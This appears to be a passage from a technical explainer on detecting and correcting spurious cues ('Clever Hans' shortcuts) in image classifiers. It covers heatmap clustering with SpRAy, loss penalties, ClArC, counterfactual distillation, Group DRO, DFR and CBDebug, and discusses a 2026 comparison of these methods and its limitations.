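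Raees and Papangelis found better results for methods that make people think harder about the advice. They list second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, and feature-based explanations among those that had no effect. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, and seven studies used simulated AI. Cognitive forcing also takes more effort, and people may be unwilling to make it for every photograph. It may be better suited to a developer who inspects a few dozen predictions before releasing a classifier than to a doctor who reads hundreds of scans a week.

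## Correcting a classifier with the help of explanations

A heatmap for one husky image can suggest that a classifier relies on snow. To correct the classifier, a developer also has to find out how widespread the reliance is and change the training data, the training loss or the network.

Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a case of this kind in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. They used a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics from small patches of a picture and passes them to a linear model. It recognised horses about as well as a neural network did. LRP heatmaps showed that, on some horse pictures, it relied mainly on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

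When the researchers removed the tag from one horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. It predicted "horse" for a picture of a sports car on a meadow after they added the tag. These edits largely answer Clark and colleagues' objection to treating a highlighted watermark as a spurious cue, because the tag changed this classifier's predictions.

### Clustering the heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues first noticed the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which takes too long for a large collection. Their method for whole collections, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), sorts heatmaps into groups:

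1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar they are and link the similar ones.
4. Use the pattern of links to estimate how many clusters there are and which heatmaps belong to each.
5. Show the clusters to a person.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe one way to carry out the third and fourth steps. The similarity of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ is

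sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Pairs that are not near neighbours get a similarity of zero. If S is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal table with each heatmap's total similarity to the others, the clusters come from the eigenvalues of

L = I − D⁻¹S

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose two heatmaps highlight the tag, two highlight the horse, and each is linked only to its partner. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two clusters. Real clusters usually have a few weak links between them, which raise some of the zeros slightly. The user therefore looks for the first large jump between eigenvalues. The corresponding eigenvectors give each heatmap a short list of coordinates. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) plots these coordinates on a two-dimensional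 map for a person to inspect.

SpRAy found four clusters for the horses: a horse with its rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. A person still has to recognise that the two tag clusters reflect the same cue and decide whether a hurdle is acceptable evidence of a horse.

SpRAy also revealed that the neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding that made each picture square. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The padding repeated the pixels at the picture's edge, which for aeroplanes were usually plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

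### Penalising attribution to irrelevant regions

Once someone has identified the cue, they can train the classifier not to respond to it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = −Σₙ log pₙ + λ₁ · Σₙ Σⱼ [Aₙⱼ · ∂(Σₖ log pₙₖ)/∂xₙⱼ]² + λ₂ · Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here pₙₖ is the probability that the classifier gives class k on example n, and pₙ is the probability it gives the correct class. The mask Aₙⱼ is 1 if a person has marked pixel j as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The middle term is therefore large when small changes to the marked pixels would change the output. The last term discourages large weights θ.

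They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Ordinary training reached 99.6% accuracy on the training pictures but only 55% on the test pictures. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

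Marking the snow in thousands of photographs would take a long time, but marking a small share of them may be enough. In an experiment with tiny coloured images, Ross and colleagues could switch the network from one rule to another with masks for only 50 examples (0.2% of the data), provided that every training batch included some of them.

The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is harder to choose, because using the cue improves the classifier's score on validation photographs that contain the same cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal.

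If nobody knows which features to mark, their method can train a series of classifiers, each penalised for using the features that mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert then chooses among them. On the digits, the second classifier already avoided the squares, but some later ones used them again.

### Suppressing a direction inside the network

A mask cannot isolate a cue such as a sepia tint. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced the ClArC methods, which instead look for the cue in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers that one of its layers produces. One way to find the direction for snow in this representation is to take the average for images of wolves on snow and subtract the average for images of wolves without snow. Using only wolves keeps the difference between wolves and huskies out of the result.

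Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) then replaces each photograph's representation a with

a′ = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

where v is the snow direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average representation without snow. Suppose the representation has two numbers and the second measures snow. If a photograph has (3, 5) and the average snow-free photograph has 1 in second place, the result is (3, 1). This works well only if the network represents snow and animals in roughly perpendicular directions. Otherwise, removing the snow also removes information about the animal.

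A later variant, RR-ClArC, leaves the representation alone and trains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the snow direction.

### Adding pictures that a teacher rejects

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) changes the training data. An image generator alters a photograph just enough to change the classifier's prediction, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. If adding snow changes the prediction from "husky" to "wolf", the teacher rejects the change. CFKD then adds the new picture to the training data with the label "husky" and retrains the classifier. It discards changes that the teacher accepts, such as a real change to the animal's face.

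The teacher needs to be able to tell wolves from huskies but doesn't need to suspect that the classifier relies on snow. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, also argue that CFKD can handle cues that heatmaps may miss, such as an object's size, a colour shift or the absence of a feature. CFKD can also supply examples for a group that has none in the training data, such as huskies on snow in the original experiment.

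### Corrections without explanations

Two common methods use only group labels, which record both the class and the cue for each photograph. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average training loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over W: max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; W))

The sum covers the n_g photographs in group g. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, the 25 huskies on snow can now determine the loss. But a large network can memorise 25 photographs and still rely on snow to classify new ones, so Group DRO needs strong weight regularisation or early stopping.

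Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of photographs from each group. It assumes that the network has already learned to detect the animal but gives the snow too much weight. In the same example, a balanced set would contain only 100 photographs, 25 from each group.

### The 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD with these two methods in April 2026. They used five collections:

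- Squares: whether a small square is dark or bright, with the background's brightness as the cue
- Smiling: whether a celebrity is smiling, with the opacity of an added watermark as the cue
- Blond: whether a celebrity is blond, with gender as the cue
- Camelyon17: whether tissue contains breast cancer metastases, with the colouring typical of each hospital as the cue
- Follicles: the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the cue

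Every dataset except Follicles had two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric version, the cue agreed with the label in 98% of the pictures in each class. In the asymmetric version, the cue appeared in half of the pictures in one class and 2% of those in the other. Each minority group had eight training and two validation pictures. The table shows worst-group accuracy, rounded to whole percentages, when the methods that need group labels received correct ones.

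| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 2 | 5 | 50 | 37 | 54 | 88 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12 | 50 | 59 | 63 | 81 | 78 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7 | 34 | 5 | 28 | 33 | 51 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1 | 2 | 43 | 14 | 65 | 84 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38 | 36 | 39 | 39 | 56 | 52 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 41 | 42 | 43 | 56 | 66 | 68 |
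| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9 | 23 | 54 | 63 | 69 | 46 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42 | 61 | 76 | 65 | 55 | 36 |
| Follicles | 48 | 71 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Average | 22 | 36 | 48 | 48 | 61 | 63 |

An explanation-based method did best on seven of the nine datasets. CFKD led on four of them, and on six by average accuracy across the groups, which Delzer and Bender treat as their main measure. The advantage was limited to CFKD and RR-ClArC, since P-ClArC did about as well as Group DRO on average. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered accuracy for the worst-performing group. The researchers could not find out why, partly because judging generated tissue images takes a specialist.

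The comparison is not independent, because Delzer and Bender both helped to develop CFKD. Some of their choices also favoured it. The teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. A human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 generated pictures for each set of 1,000. DFR is meant to use pictures held out of the original training, but here it used 32 training pictures on most datasets, and the classifier had usually memorised them. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it was used to repair one that already relied on the cue. These choices gave every method the same starting classifier, but they also mean the table is not a reliable measure of how DFR and Group DRO perform with more data.

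### Finding the small groups

The correct group labels are rarely available in practice, so Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain them with SpRAy. This worked almost perfectly on Squares. On symmetric Smiling, only 6 of the 30 pictures that SpRAy assigned to one minority group belonged there. On Blond, it tended to group people by background colour instead of gender, and the researchers could not get usable labels for either version. They got results for five of the nine datasets.

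Even these labels took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never succeeded, so after trying many settings, the researchers drew the clusters by hand on maps of the heatmaps. They also knew which cue they were looking for, and doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) get similar information from a classifier designed to be explained. A concept bottleneck model first scores a picture for concepts such as "beach" or "grass", then predicts the class from those scores. An expert can delete "beach" from a bird classifier, but other concepts may still carry the same information, or the classifier may have relied on "beach" so heavily that it does badly without it.

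Their method, CBDebug, therefore uses the deleted concept's scores to reweight the training pictures before retraining. A second model learns to distinguish the real pairs of concept scores and class labels from pairs with the labels shuffled. If it gives a pair the probability η of being shuffled, the picture's weight is

u = η / (1 − η)

In the example with 1,000 photographs, shuffling would put about 250 in each group. A perfect second model would give each of the 475 wolves on snow a weight of 0.53 and each of the 25 wolves off snow a weight of 10, so both groups would count equally. Because a few heavily weighted photographs can make training unstable, CBDebug also alters photographs that follow the spurious pattern, for example by mixing bamboo into a photograph of a water bird on water. Enouen and Galhotra report that worst-group accuracy improved by 26% over the original model in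 the best case. The method requires a classifier with readable concepts.

### Choosing a corrected classifier

Every correction method has settings, and researchers have to choose among the classifiers that different settings produce. Delzer and Bender mostly chose the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation pictures. When a minority group has only two validation pictures, its accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and one picture moves the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A classifier that is right on half of all such pictures has a one in four chance of scoring 100% on those two. The more settings the researchers try, the more likely they are to select a classifier that scored well by chance.

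This probably explains some of the strangest results. On symmetric Smiling, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 5% with correct labels and 41% with SpRAy's poor labels. RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy fell from 33% to 13%, although the search had also produced a much better classifier that was not identified using the validation pictures.

CFKD avoids group labels by choosing the classifier with the highest *feedback accuracy*, the share of generated changes that the teacher accepts. This choice depends on the generator finding the cue and the teacher judging the changes correctly.

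### Checking that the cue is gone

A clean heatmap after correction is weak evidence that the classifier has stopped using the background, especially if the correction trained it to produce such a heatmap. Suppose the "wolf" score is 0.1 when snow covers less than 5% of a photograph, 0.9 when it covers more than 10%, and rises in between. If no training photograph falls between 5% and 10%, the score is flat around every one of them, so the gradient over the snow and the penalty of Ross and colleagues are both zero. Yet replacing all the snow in a snowy photograph with grass lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1. RR-ClArC has a similar weakness because its penalty also uses gradients and covers only one direction in the representation.

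In the digit experiment, the convincing evidence was the accuracy on pictures with random squares, rather than the heatmaps. The equivalent test for the husky classifier is to swap the backgrounds of photographs that were not used to correct it or to choose the settings, and count how many predictions change. Some of the swaps should replace the whole background, in case the classifier now relies on the trees instead of the snow. Worst-group accuracy is also needed, because a classifier could ignore the snow and still be unable to tell the animals apart. With 100 huskies on snow and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy would usually be within about 8 percentage points of the true value.
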